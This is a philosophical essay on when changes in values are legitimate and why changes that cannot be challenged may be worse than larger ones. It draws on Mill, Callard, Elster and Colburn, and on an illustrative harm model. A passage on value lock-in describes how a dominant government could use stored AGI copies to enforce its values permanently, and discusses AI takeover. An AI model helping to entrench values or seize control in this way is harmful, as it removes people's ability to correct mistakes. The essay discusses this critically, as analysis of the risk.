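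Callard answers that a person can have an inkling of a value before she fully grasps it. A student in a music class might promise herself chocolate for sitting through a symphony, yet turn down any shortcut to a good grade that taught her nothing about music. Callard says she acts for a "proleptic" reason, one that appeals partly to who she is now but that only the person she is trying to become will fully understand. The earlier self is therefore trying to live up to a standard set by the later self.

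Philosophers often compare a person's character to a boat that its crew must repair at sea, because nobody can step outside her own values to examine them. Callard accepts this but argues that people can still change their values radically from within, just as the crew could gradually turn a rowboat into a warship while on board.

Giving authority to the later self sounds like the reasoning that Harman distrusts. A recruit in Elsa's cult might also sense that the older members see something she does not, and work hard to see it. Callard even says that aspirants pretend to themselves that they enjoy the work, and that they close themselves off from some experiences. Effort and sincerity therefore aren't enough to distinguish learning from indoctrination.

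Her account of teachers and friends suggests a better test. An aspirant needs help from people who already hold the value, but she relies on them less over time. Daniel, for example, will soon choose his own records and may disagree with his friend about them. If members of a group still need constant pressure after years, or aren't allowed to disagree with their teachers, they are probably not learning to see a value for themselves.

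In his *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration* (2019), the philosopher Paul Katsafanas doubts that aspiration needs a special kind of reason. His evidence is his own experience of running. He hated it at first, but he liked being outdoors and clearing his mind. He made himself keep going, running became easier, and he came to love it for its own sake. At each stage he had enough ordinary reasons to run, and only the balance of reasons changed. This simpler account would also fit Daniel, who could respect his friend's taste and want to know what lay behind it.

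However, it would also fit the doctor. Each time she shortened her conversations, patients were waiting, and that was a sufficient reason. Reasonable steps can still lead to a bad result if each one makes the person a little worse at judging the next.

### Influences that prevent reflection

The philosopher John Christman judges whether a person is autonomous, or self-governing, with respect to a desire by looking at the desire's history. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993) quotes his three conditions. First, the person did not resist the desire's development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had. Second, this lack of resistance was not due to factors that inhibit self-reflection. Third, her reflection was at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

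Elsa may not have resisted and might easily meet the first condition, but she fails the second because the cult's drugs and pressure kept her from reflecting. This judgment does not depend on any opinion about jazz.

The second condition answers a common objection to theories that rely on reflection. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman imagines a woman brought up to obey her husband. She does not want to wash the dishes, but on reflection she wishes she did not have such disobedient desires. If reflection always took priority over desire, she would govern herself better by suppressing her reluctance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), critics argue that oppression can distort a person's reflection as much as her desires. To check that reflection, she would have to reflect on it in turn, and so on without end. Conditions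 like Christman's avoid the regress by requiring that nothing distorted the initial reflection.

Christman's conditions concern how a desire developed, but a self-sealing change can weaken a person's judgment after that. A woman might think carefully for a year, join a religious order that forbids outside books and visitors, and after twenty years be unable to seriously consider leaving. Nothing inhibited her reflection while her desire to join developed, so the change is legitimate by Christman's standard and probably by Ammann's, but it is self-sealing. A change can also be illegitimate without being self-sealing. If Elsa escapes from the cult with her mind intact and still loves jazz, she can judge and reverse that change as well as Daniel can.

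Mele reports that Christman told him he wanted to require minimal rationality in the present as well as while the desire developed. Mele calls this a step in a promising direction. It would help with the woman in the religious order, since someone could ask how well she can reflect now.

### Sour grapes

People can sometimes reason well but be wrong about why they hold a value. *Sour grapes*, a chapter by the social theorist Jon Elster first published in 1983, takes its title from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls a preference like the fox's adaptive, meaning that it formed through unknowing adjustment to the options available. He uses this idea against utilitarians who judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. By their measure, the fox loses nothing when someone keeps him from the grapes, since he no longer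 wants them, even though he stopped wanting them only because he could not have them.

The same thing could distort B's survey. An old man who has no hope of getting companionship visits may come to find visitors tiring. He then reports that he is satisfied with his care, and the government counts him as a supporter of the ranking.

Adjusting to one's circumstances is often wise. The old man might openly decide to take up correspondence chess because he can't have visitors. Elster calls this character planning and does not object to it. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never properly explains how character planning differs from forming adaptive preferences. Unconscious formation alone can't distinguish adaptive preferences, because the desire for food also forms unconsciously. Nor can the difference be that a person's desires about her desires guide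 character planning, because the obedient wife has such desires too, and they may themselves be adaptive.

Ben Colburn defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly, and he argues that the fault in adaptive preferences is covert influence. An influence is covert if it could no longer explain the preference once the person knew about it. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and people in the audience want ice cream and think it is because ice cream is delicious. If they learn the truth, they may find independent reasons to want it or may reject the desire, but they can't go on sincerely wanting it just because of the hidden frames. Similarly, Aesop's fox can't believe that the grapes are sour while knowing that he believes it only because they are out of reach. Character planning,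 in which people deliberately shape their own desires, is not covert because it works even when they know what is going on.

*Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (Colburn 2015) goes further, holding that satisfying a preference makes a person's life go better only if the preference has no covert explanation. But *Colburn on Covert Influences* (Bruckner 2011) replies that Colburn's earlier article does not establish that anything is wrong with covertly formed preferences. One reason to sympathize with Bruckner's conclusion is that the grapes might really be sour. The hidden cause shows that the fox did not check whether they were, which is a reason to check now.

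Covert influence also differs from damage to the ability to judge. If someone lifts the fox up to the vine, he can taste a grape. Someone can tell the old man why he may have stopped wanting visitors and send him one for an afternoon. But the doctor can learn the whole history of how her conversations became shorter and still not hear the fear in a patient's voice, because she needs to regain a skill and information alone won't restore it.

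### Judging the value itself

All these accounts leave out the content of the new value. Suppose a man reasons carefully and under no pressure until he concludes that the suffering of foreigners does not matter. The way he changed would pass Ammann's test and meet Christman's conditions, but most people would say the main thing wrong is his conclusion.

Someone who believes in objective moral standards can judge a change in values by those standards. If cruelty is wrong whatever anyone thinks, it remains wrong when people change their minds. The standard exists even if nobody currently uses it, so the standpoint problem becomes a problem about whose judgment to trust. An objectivist therefore has no reason to agree with Ammann that it is confusing, and perhaps confused, to ask whether a value change is good in itself.

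Some philosophers of autonomy would also consider the content of a person's values, because by purely procedural standards someone can freely choose a life of servitude and count as autonomous. Some of them would therefore require an autonomous person to be able to recognise certain moral norms. Christman replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* that people in diverse societies disagree deeply about such lives. He adds that procedural theories are stricter than critics think, because endorsement does not count if conditions effectively prevent reflection, and that it is unclear whether the victims in these examples could reflect.

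Objectivists have the stronger argument about the man who dismisses foreigners' suffering. A fair procedure can't make his conclusion acceptable, and anyone who judged value changes only by procedure would miss what is worst about this one. But objectivists have to discover the moral standards, and for this they need the same reasoning, moral perception and open debate as everyone else. If two of them disagree about whether children owe their parents care, they can't settle who is right just by agreeing that an objective answer exists.

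The real disagreement is about true values that leave people unable to question them. An objectivist who is certain that such a value is correct might be glad of this, but someone less certain would want people to keep the ability to question it in case it is wrong.

### Keeping values fixed

Another proposal is to protect people's terminal values, meaning what they want for its own sake, from any change. Suppose someone offers a father a pill that would make him perfectly content never to see his children again. He should refuse, even though he would be happy after taking it. He judges the pill by the values he has now, and this seems right. If people always refused changes to their terminal values on this basis, the standard would not change, and the problem of which standpoint to judge from would not arise.

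Philosophers sometimes describe the difference between beliefs and values as a difference in "direction of fit". People should change their beliefs to fit the world, but they try to change the world to fit their values. Ammann argues that once people accept that values can develop, it is no longer obvious whether the values or the world should change when the two don't fit. Someone who never lets experience change her values can't refine them. A rule that protected everyone's terminal values would have prevented the change in values that kept Daniel awake at the concert.

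The rule would also protect the results of past manipulation. A reader of Ammann's work pointed out that powerful people have caused much value change for their own ends, for example when leaders stir up aggressive nationalism. If a country froze its values after such a campaign, it would keep the nationalism. Ammann agreed and replied that nobody judges value changes from outside history, since earlier changes have already affected both what people value and what they can know. Many people are also unsure what they value, so there may be no precise set of values to protect.

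The father doesn't need such a strict rule to refuse the pill. He has particular reasons to keep loving his children and to distrust a pill that would change him without giving him any reason to change. He could refuse it and still let a long talk with his daughter change his mind about what makes a good father.

### Children, a bridge and a button

Education is a difficult case for any test based on self-determination. Callard acknowledges that other people manage a person's ethical development in early childhood. A four-year-old does not choose to learn that hitting is wrong, and she can't redirect the lessons. If this made a value change illegitimate, every upbringing would be too. Ammann names parenting and education as areas where she wants to test her account, and she does not claim to have solved the problem.

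With children, it is more useful to ask whether they will later be able to judge the values they were taught. Parents can raise a child in a strict faith and also teach her to read widely, argue and earn her own living, so that at twenty-five she can examine the faith and keep it or leave it. Other parents might teach the same faith but keep their daughter from books and from anyone who thinks differently, so she grows up without the means to judge it.

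This standard is not neutral. Devout parents might reasonably object that a school that trains children to question everything is teaching a value of its own. But a school can teach children how to question a faith without requiring them to question it constantly.

The next case is a good change that can't be stopped halfway. One reader compared it to a hanging bridge on which stopping in the middle would be dangerous. He argued that such a change could be acceptable, even if nobody could correct its course, as long as the person would endorse it both as she is now and as she would be if she knew more. Ammann saw the force of this argument but replied that there may be several such better-informed selves, and that nobody knows what they would accept. Callard argues in *Proleptic Reasons* that learning a new value cannot be analysed as satisfying the values one already has. If so, another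 difficulty is that a person's present values may not determine what her better-informed self would want.

A change in values can still be worth making even if it bypasses the person's judgment for a time. A heavy drinker may ask a clinic to keep him inside for thirty days and ignore his pleas to leave. Colburn allows that someone who has failed to change his own character could openly decide to let an expert in covert persuasion do it for him. In both cases the person chooses freely beforehand, but the condition he is in afterward matters just as much. The drinker comes out with a clearer head and can decide whether to drink again. If the expert in persuasion leaves his client unable to wonder whether the treatment was a mistake, the client's earlier consent does not make up for that.

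Ammann says her criterion would forbid pressing a button that would magically make everyone in the world peaceful, unless the process somehow let each person back out. She concedes that people who follow the criterion will sometimes miss value changes that would be good from many points of view. She accepts this because she thinks giving up on legitimacy risks much worse outcomes.

If the button works as described, not pressing it allows enormous harm, because pressing it would prevent every future war. Ammann's position is stronger as a rule for the real world, where the person with the button may be wrong about what it does, or may say "peaceful" and mean "obedient". It is weaker if she knows for certain that the button would only end war, since she would then find it hard to explain to a refugee why she had not pressed it.

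The answer also depends on what people could do afterwards. A change that removed their desire to fight would be illegitimate but contestable if they could still read history, argue that some wars are just and decide to undo it. If they could no longer recognise an aggressor, or understand why anyone had ever resisted one, the change would be self-sealing as well as illegitimate. Ammann's criterion forbids both changes, but the second is clearly worse.

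### Finding the damage without agreeing on values

Two citizens of B can disagree completely about loneliness and still agree about much of what has happened to B's ability to judge. One might think loneliness should count heavily in decisions about care, while the other thinks it is no business of the state.

Both citizens can make several checks without taking a view on loneliness. Institutions are the easiest to check, since both can see that the appeals panel has closed and that nobody trains assessors any more. They can also test whether officials find the flaws in arguments on a neutral subject, and ask them to name an objection to the ranking that would change their minds.

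Changes in moral perception are harder to judge, because people often disagree about whether someone has lost an insight or a prejudice. A man may feel nothing when he sees an interracial couple, although his grandfather would have been disturbed. The grandfather might have said that the younger man had lost his moral sense, while most people today would say that he is free of a prejudice.

Noticing something is different from caring about it. The grandson no longer responds as his grandfather did, but he can still tell which couples would have upset him and explain why. The officials in B who can't distinguish a lonely applicant from a quiet one have lost the ability to notice loneliness. The two citizens could check this by asking the officials to interview twenty applicants whose circumstances the citizens already know. The citizen who thinks loneliness is irrelevant should accept the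 result, even if it doesn't bother him.

This separation does not always work. Callard points out that appreciating a value can depend on fine distinctions a beginner cannot yet make. Someone who stops caring about music may gradually also hear less in it. A listening test could show this loss, but whether it matters depends on whether music is worth hearing, which is a question about values. Some losses of this kind may matter as little as forgetting how to steer by the stars.

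People can often detect damage to the ability to judge values without agreeing on values, but they can't decide how serious the damage is without some judgment about what is worth being able to notice. They also need a reason to care about the ability at all. Anyone who admits she might be wrong has one. Someone who is certain she is right may have one too, if others disagree with her, because she can't persuade them with an argument they are no longer able to follow.

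## Why might a small change that cannot be challenged be worse than a large one that can?

The possibility of being wrong about values supports an argument that country B, which gave loneliness a little less weight and closed its appeals panel, may have done worse than country A, which dropped a whole duty. The argument has four premises:

1. People can be wrong about values.
2. They correct a mistaken value only if someone notices the mistake and people can act on it.
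3. A self-sealing change makes it harder to notice the mistake or to act on it. It therefore lowers the correction rate, the chance per year that people recognise and reverse a mistaken change.
4. The lower the correction rate, the longer the mistake and its harm last on average.

A small mistake can therefore do more harm than a large one if it lasts long enough. This argument applies only if B's new value is a mistake, which it may not be.

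The argument works equally well whether "wrong" has an objective meaning or a simple subjective one. On the subjective meaning, a person is wrong about a value if she would give it up after enough reflection in good conditions.

### Mill on fallible ages

Mill observed in *On Liberty* (1859) that every age has held opinions that later ages found false or even ridiculous, and he expected later ages to reject many opinions of his own time. He noted that people admit they are fallible, but few take precautions against it. Those who distrust their own judgment usually trust their party, church or social class instead. It doesn't bother them that the accident that made a man an Anglican in London would have made him a Buddhist in Peking.

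Mill then asked why human affairs are not in a worse state, given how badly most people judge. He answered that people can correct their mistakes through discussion and experience. They need both, because few facts are clear without discussion. For example, B's hospitals might notice that they are admitting more old people who live alone, but somebody has to suggest that the ranking is the cause. Mill wrote that people can rely on human judgment "only when the means of setting it right are kept constantly at hand".

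Mill considered the objection that governments always have to act on fallible judgment. Past governments have levied bad taxes and fought unjust wars, yet nobody concludes that governments should never tax or fight, so the objection holds that they may also ban an opinion they sincerely believe to be harmful. Mill replied that people may presume an opinion true because nobody has refuted it despite every opportunity, but that this is very different from presuming it true in order to prevent anyone from refuting it. By this reasoning, B was entitled to try the ranking, but once it had closed the panel, it could no longer treat the lack of successful appeals as a sign that the ranking was fair.

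Mill's argument is about losing the means of correction, so it applies to B even though Mill was thinking of censorship and social pressure and B has silenced nobody. It makes little difference to a lonely applicant whether the person who removed those means was a censor or an official who thought nobody needed them any more.

### What it is worth to wait and learn

Economists formalized this argument for wilderness and forests. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that when the development of wild land cannot be undone, preserving the land is worth more than a simple comparison of expected benefits suggests, because people may learn more about its value in the meantime. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result using the example of a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public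 forests. He proved that planners who replace each uncertain benefit with its average make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

The OECD's guide *Quasi-option value* describes a forest that a planner can clear for farming now or later. If the planner keeps the forest for now and it turns out to contain valuable genetic information, preserving it for good yields 320 in total. If the information turns out to be worth much less, preserving it for good yields only 60. Keeping the forest for now and clearing it later yields 140 in either case.

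Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely and clearing the forest today yields 200. A planner who has to make a permanent decision now should clear it, because preserving it yields only 190 on average. But a planner who can wait will find out which kind of forest it is, then preserve a valuable one for 320 or clear an ordinary one for 140, for an average of 230. The extra 30 is the quasi-option value, the expected gain from waiting compared with the better of the two immediate decisions.

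Waiting helps the planner only because he learns something in the meantime. The OECD notes that delay brings no gain if nothing can resolve the uncertainty. B has done nothing as irreversible as clearing a forest, since its parliament could scrap the ranking in an afternoon. But B has lost the chance to learn, because the people who might have discovered that loneliness deserved more weight have gone. B is like a planner who keeps the forest but dismisses the biologists. He will never find out what the forest is worth, so waiting no longer gains him the extra 30.

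Estimates of how much this value matters vary widely. In a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues, described by the OECD, it justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as what the forest is worth to the rest of the world. Corrigan and colleagues asked 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa. The compensation people implicitly wanted for committing immediately, rather than a year later when they would know more, was over 75% of what they were willing to pay. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* also finds an exception to the theory, in which the case for caution fails if people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

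Waiting can also do irreversible damage. The OECD gives the example of global warming. A country may never recover the money it spends on cutting emissions, but it also can't undo the warming that happens while it waits for better science. Similarly, if a country debates for twenty years whether old people deserve company, many of them will be left alone until they die.

### Two mistakes in numbers

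The following numbers are made up to show how a smaller yearly harm can add up to more than a larger one. Suppose both countries' changes are mistakes, and a mistake does harm M every year until people correct it. If the correction rate h stays constant, the mistake lasts 1/h years on average, so its expected total harm is M/h.

A's change does 10 units of harm a year. A still has a free press, an opposition and people who speak up for the old duty, so its correction rate stays at 0.10, or roughly one chance in ten each year. On average, the mistake lasts ten years and does 100 units of harm.

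B's change does only 2 units of harm a year. Its correction rate also starts at 0.10 but falls as the assessors retire and people forget what the panel was for. After t years the rate is 0.10 × e^(−0.1t), which is less than 0.04 after ten years and about 0.005 after thirty. The chance that B still hasn't corrected its mistake after t years is exp(−(1 − e^(−0.1t))). This falls toward exp(−1), so B has about a 37% chance of never correcting its mistake.

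The expected total harm grows as follows:

| Years since the change | A | B | B, if it had stayed contestable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63 | 14 | 13 |
| 50 | 99 | 46 | 20 |
| 123 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 500 | 100 | 378 | 20 |

B's harm catches up with A's after about 123 years. After that, it grows by roughly 0.74 units a year (37% of 2) forever. If B had kept its panel and its assessors, its total harm would have been 20 units, so nearly all of the 378 units come from losing the means of correction.

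The figures for B are averages of very different outcomes. In 63% of cases, B corrects its mistake, usually within ten years, and the harm is much smaller than is typical for A. In the other 37%, the harm passes 100 after fifty years and never stops growing.

The comparison also depends on how likely each change is to be a mistake. If A has a 50% chance of being a mistake and B has a 10% chance, A's expected harm is 50, while B's is about 38 even after 500 years.

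### When the large change is worse

A's mistake is worse for the first 123 years, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today should worry more about A.

The date when B overtakes A depends heavily on how fast B's correction rate falls. If the rate fell by about 2% a year instead of about 10%, fewer than 1% of such mistakes would be permanent, and B would take roughly 5,500 years to overtake A.

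Economists often discount the future, counting a harm for less the later it happens. At a discount rate of 3% a year, A's expected harm is about 77 and B's about 32, however far ahead one looks. B's is greater only if the rate is below about 0.9%. Some philosophers object to counting later people's suffering for less just because it is later. There is also an economic argument for a low rate. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) finds that when people are unsure what they will want, the value of keeping options open can, under certain conditions, have the same effect as a lower discount rate.

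B might also get outside help, for instance if a neighbouring country that kept its assessors published embarrassing comparisons. If such events add a constant 1% a year to B's correction rate, its expected harm stays below 83 and never exceeds A's. A small mistake therefore does more expected harm than a large one only if its chance of correction falls almost to zero.

Mill thought that true opinions get some help of this kind, because over the ages people keep rediscovering a suppressed truth until it reappears at a lucky moment and survives. But he called it a pleasant falsehood that truth always defeats persecution, and he pointed out that the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther and failed each time. Whether B's expected harm would stay below A's depends on how often rediscovery happens. Once in a hundred years, on average, would be often enough, but once in five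 hundred years would not.

The formula M/h fits harms that stop when people correct the mistake. It does not fit killing, which correction cannot undo. If A's change had been a campaign of murder that its horrified citizens ended after two years, its quick end would not be a reason to call it milder than B's ranking.

Such campaigns are also often hard to challenge, because the victims include the people who would object. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, gives the example of the Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France. The crusade that Pope Innocent III launched against them in 1209 killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 there were no Cathars left in Europe. Mill listed the same crusade among successful persecutions.

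### How long a mistake could last

A mistake that does little harm each year can do more harm in total than a worse one if it lasts much longer. Writers on value lock-in, a state in which one set of values lasts for a very long time and is very hard to change, therefore pay most attention to duration. In his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot but may set in a beautiful or a deformed shape. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls three of his claims contentious: that society is still malleable, that people can shape future values, and that history tends to move from early flexibility to later rigidity.

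MacAskill finds lock-in hard to define. He doesn't limit it to states that nobody is able to leave, because he also wants to include rulers who could change their minds but never will. He prefers a definition from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature of society is locked in once its long-run outcome has become much less uncertain. Values are locked in globally when everyone powerful holds values from a much smaller set than was possible before, and is very unlikely to adopt values outside that set.

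By this definition, lock-in doesn't require anyone to lose the ability to judge. A small elite could keep a country's values fixed for ever while everyone else criticised them intelligently but couldn't change them. B's change is self-sealing, but it may not last, since an invasion could end it next year.

B might never be corrected. Values have always changed so far, but MacAskill compares them to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles. They have changed partly because rulers die and their successors think differently, and because new technology and foreign rivals disrupt rulers' plans. He argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, could remove all these causes of change. A government that dominated the world could order an AGI to enforce a constitution, and store copies of the AGI in many places. From time to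 time, the government could reload the original to check whether later versions had drifted. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant by the US Constitution.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution of this kind could pursue its values for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They argue that this is feasible but say little about how likely anyone is to do it. In the model, B's expected harm after a million years would be about 736,000 units, while A's would still be 100.

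Some methods of preserving values would also stop people from judging them. MacAskill imagines people who can edit their own minds and choose both to obey a religious teacher and to keep wanting to obey. A ruler who could design the next generation would not need to spy on it, because its members would sincerely support him. Finnveden and his co-authors mention that an institution determined to keep its values could go as far as stopping any philosophical reasoning that might change them.

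The rulers would not need such powerful methods at the start. MacAskill describes a world government that can keep power for only ten years but uses that time to secure another twenty, then forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each period is twice as long as the one before and the government has a 95% chance of surviving each, it has about a 60% chance of surviving ten periods, which add up to more than 10,000 years.

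The economist Robin Hanson argues that immortality does not make values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, he points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values often change greatly. Software can also last for ever, but people keep changing it and it decays. He thinks MacAskill's argument for lock-in needs one AI system to become powerful enough to take over the world very quickly, which he considers unlikely.

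Hanson is right about immortality, but the AGI in MacAskill's example could consult an exact copy of its founders, which a city can't do. Someone would still have to want such an arrangement and have the power to impose it. The argument about B doesn't depend on any of this, since 123 years are enough in the model. But the correction rate must stay close to zero for that long, which has been hard to arrange in human institutions.

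### Does open debate favour better values?

In the model, A corrects its mistake once and never repeats it. Suppose instead that A returns to the mistake an average of forty years after each correction and takes ten years to correct it again. It is then wrong a fifth of the time and suffers an average of 2 units of harm a year. B suffers at most 2 units a year, even if it never corrects anything. If A relapses more often than this, B's change is less harmful, however long it lasts.

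The argument therefore assumes, without stating it, that open debate reverses bad changes more often than good ones. Suppose a country always holds one of two values, a good one or a bad one. It moves from the bad value to the good one at a yearly rate c, and from the good one to the bad one at a rate e. In the long run it holds the good value for a share c/(c + e) of the time. If it corrects mistakes twice as fast as it makes them, that share is two thirds. If the two rates are equal, the share is half, which is no better than chance.

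Another country seals whatever value it holds today. If its citizens are 80% likely to be right, they have an 80% chance of being right forever. With open debate, they would do better in the long run only if they corrected mistakes more than four times as fast as they made them. So someone who trusts her present values and distrusts debate can coherently want to seal them.

But she needs a reason for her confidence. If she trusts her values because they have survived centuries of argument, she can't also think that argument is no more reliable than a coin toss. Mill made a similar point when he wrote that people are justified in acting on an opinion only because others are free to disprove it. This reply doesn't work against someone who trusts her values because she believes God revealed them.

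Mill's evidence for the hidden premise is weak. He thought people's opinions and conduct are mostly rational, and that this must come from correcting errors, since most people judge so badly. But the standpoint problem applies here too, because people in a country whose values had drifted at random for three centuries would also look back and see progress.

His claim about rediscovery is more convincing for facts than for values. If a government suppresses a discovery about the planets, the next astronomer can still observe them. The nearest equivalent for values is that bad ones tend to hurt people, who then complain. Lonely applicants, for example, will stay lonely whatever the ranking gives them. This probably gives open debate some advantage, but it can't be decisive, because good changes also hurt people, and slaveholders complained loudly about abolition.

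According to Stein's review, *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, MacAskill wants to leave values open to later generations because they may disagree with people today and will probably have greater insight. This assumes that values tend to improve. In passages that Hanson quotes, MacAskill says that reason, reflection and empathy are the most important ways of improving moral views. But he also says that cultures spread through conquest, immigration and population growth, and he accepts that a higher birth rate doesn't make a society morally better. Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values so far. If conquest, immigration and population growth have caused most of the changes, there is little reason to expect c to be much larger than e.

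The hidden premise is also more plausible for some kinds of openness than for others. A panel that hears from people hurt by a decision is likely to find mistakes. An election campaign in which the richer side buys most of the advertising is also open, but there is less reason to expect the better value to win.

### Gains that people want to keep

Most people do not want the abolition of slavery to be open to reversal. If it is good for people to be able to challenge and reverse a change in values, this attitude looks like a mistake.

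But a moral gain can last even when people are free to challenge it. In a free country, anyone may write a book defending slavery. Hardly anyone does, and a reader could see what was wrong with it. Abolition is safe there because people can judge it, and each generation that does reaches the same conclusion.

People also remain free to judge a gain after the law entrenches it. The US Constitution has banned slavery since 1865, and many critics still argue that the ban's exception for the punishment of crime was wrong.

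Slavery, by contrast, silenced the people who had most to say against it. Enslaved Americans couldn't vote, and several states made it a crime to teach them to read. A lasting ban on slavery therefore protects a society's ability to correct its mistakes. MacAskill describes a more general "lock-in paradox", in which people have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson warns that central powers strong enough to protect a long period of moral reflection might themselves lock in values. That is a serious concern about a world authority that limits competition between countries, but it has much less force against a ban on owning people.

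Mill thought one could almost measure human well-being by the number and importance of the truths that nobody contests any more. He still counted the end of the argument as a loss, though a smaller one than the gain. People who never hear an opinion challenged forget the reasons for it, and eventually they may forget what it means. They are also likely to give it up at the first objection they hear, however weak. Mill therefore wanted teachers to find a substitute for the missing opponents, as Socrates did by questioning people and medieval schools did with formal disputations. Students who have had to answer a capable advocate of slavery will probably defend abolition better than students who have only learned when it happened.

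Thomas Jefferson wrote to Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), another essay by MacAskill, quotes this letter in support of laws that lapse unless a legislature renews them. MacAskill finds such laws most compelling where people don't yet know enough to decide well, as with the rights of AI systems or the use of resources in space. But people can keep a value open to challenge without giving it an expiry date. A ban on slavery would be badly suited to one, because slavery would become legal again if the legislature deadlocked when the ban came up for renewal.

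The objection is harder to answer if making the gain permanent seems to have no downside. One example is a treatment that would leave everyone permanently unable to think about slavery and change nothing else. Like the button that makes everyone peaceful, it would be hard to refuse if it were certain to work as described. In practice, people who can't think about slavery might fail to recognise it under another name, such as a labour contract that a worker can never leave.

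Someone would also have to choose which values deserved to be put beyond challenge. Mill warned about such choices with the example of Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor whom he considered the most enlightened man of his time. Marcus Aurelius held ethical views that Mill could hardly tell apart from Christ's, yet he persecuted the Christians because he believed their religion would break society apart.

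## What has corrected societies' values in the past?

If open debate does reverse bad changes more often than good ones, it must provide something that even a ruler as thoughtful as Marcus Aurelius lacked. Scholars disagree about what that is. Some think people reason their way out of mistaken values, and others think the victims have to force everyone else to notice the harm. Still others think new moral feelings spread from person to person and the reasons come later. Robin Hanson thinks cultures with bad values used to lose out to their neighbours, and that this no longer happens.

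### Reasoning towards consistency

People sometimes change a value because they notice that two of their judgments are inconsistent. The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar give the example of Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter hiding from the Nazis. A mother in a rural village agreed to shelter him once she realised there was no essential difference between him and her own son. Similarly, someone who would be horrified to see her own children enslaved might ask why it is acceptable to enslave anyone else's.

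But a person who protects her son and turns away a stranger contradicts herself only if she already believes the two are alike in every way that matters. Slaveholders denied that the people they enslaved were like them in every way that matters. Even when people see an inconsistency, they can't work out from logic alone which judgment to give up.

Defenders of American slavery answered abolitionists by comparing it to inequalities and restraints that were already accepted. When abolitionists quoted the golden rule, slavery's defenders replied that the rule had always been compatible with differences of rank. They answered objections to chains by pointing to military discipline. They also compared the slaves' lack of a vote to women's, which most abolitionists accepted.

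Clever people who opposed slavery could make moral mistakes too. In the Prindle Institute podcast *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), the philosopher discusses the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French thinker who agreed that slavery grievously violated people's rights. He feared that sudden emancipation would ruin the economy and the slaveholders, so he proposed freeing slaves over several decades. Yet he wanted women to have equal rights at once. Anderson thinks the difference shows bias. Condorcet could have answered that letting women vote would not bankrupt anyone, but he would still have had to explain why protecting slaveholders' fortunes justified delaying rights he had already recognised.

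John Newton, who wrote the hymn *Amazing Grace*, took even longer to see that the slave trade was wrong. He captained a slave ship in the early 1750s. Gresham College's *Slavery* quotes his journal from the coast of West Africa, in which he thanks divine providence for the timely discovery of a planned revolt and records putting boys "slightly in the thumb screws" to make them confess. He was deeply religious and had no moral scruples about this, according to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*. He published his condemnation of the trade in 1788, more than thirty years after his last voyage and a year after campaigners had founded a committee to abolish it. He had known the facts all along, but other people had now begun asking about them.

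Individual reasoning probably matters most early on, when a few people notice a problem that everyone around them accepts. In the 1740s the New Jersey Quaker John Woolman wrote out a bill of sale for an enslaved woman, felt uneasy, and later refused to write any more. He then spent years persuading other Quakers to oppose slavery, long before there was a mass movement against it. A society that relied on such reasoning would need schools that teach people to follow an argument, and enough tolerance to let a few dissenters act on their conclusions.

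### Challenge from those who bear the cost

Anderson doubts that reasoning can do much to correct people who benefit from a moral mistake. She starts from contractualism, the view that moral principles are the ones everyone could accept together. If that is right, philosophers can't discover them alone, because they don't know what other people can accept. Powerful people also make the rules, and they easily persuade themselves that everyone is content. Medical researchers use blind trials to control for wishful thinking, and Anderson thinks moral inquiry needs some equivalent.

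Anderson uses the term contention for everything people do to complain about a rule, demand that it change and interfere with its normal operation. Slaveholders filled volumes with claims that their slaves were happier than northern factory workers. Anderson answers that slaves kept escaping to the North, while free workers did not go south in large numbers asking to be enslaved. Slaves also broke tools and left plantations without a pass. She counts each such act as evidence because it showed that somebody did not accept the arrangement. Contention has to be disruptive because people who can carry on as before can ignore their critics.

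The British campaign against slavery developed most of the tools that social movements use today. Anderson (2014), in *Interview by Simon Cushing*, describes how its members formed local chapters, collected evidence, and reported how legislators had voted. But she concedes that the same tools work for bad causes. She wants to identify the movements that lead to moral learning without assuming that today's values are right, and she suggests asking whether a movement counteracts the biases of the powerful. This can be hard to answer, because the powerful may describe themselves as vulnerable. John C. Calhoun, a South Carolina senator and slavery's best-known defender, presented white Southerners as a vulnerable minority facing a Northern majority. The flaw in his argument becomes clear when one looks at who was enslaving whom, but slaveholders did not accept that slaves' complaints counted.

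Trying out a new arrangement can also provide evidence, though people may disagree about what that evidence shows. After emancipation, Jamaica's sugar production fell sharply, partly because many freed people preferred to farm their own land. Planters concluded that free labour had failed. The freed people could reply that working for themselves was the point of being free. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, argues that such experiments are more likely to correct moral bias when everyone affected can help design and interpret them.

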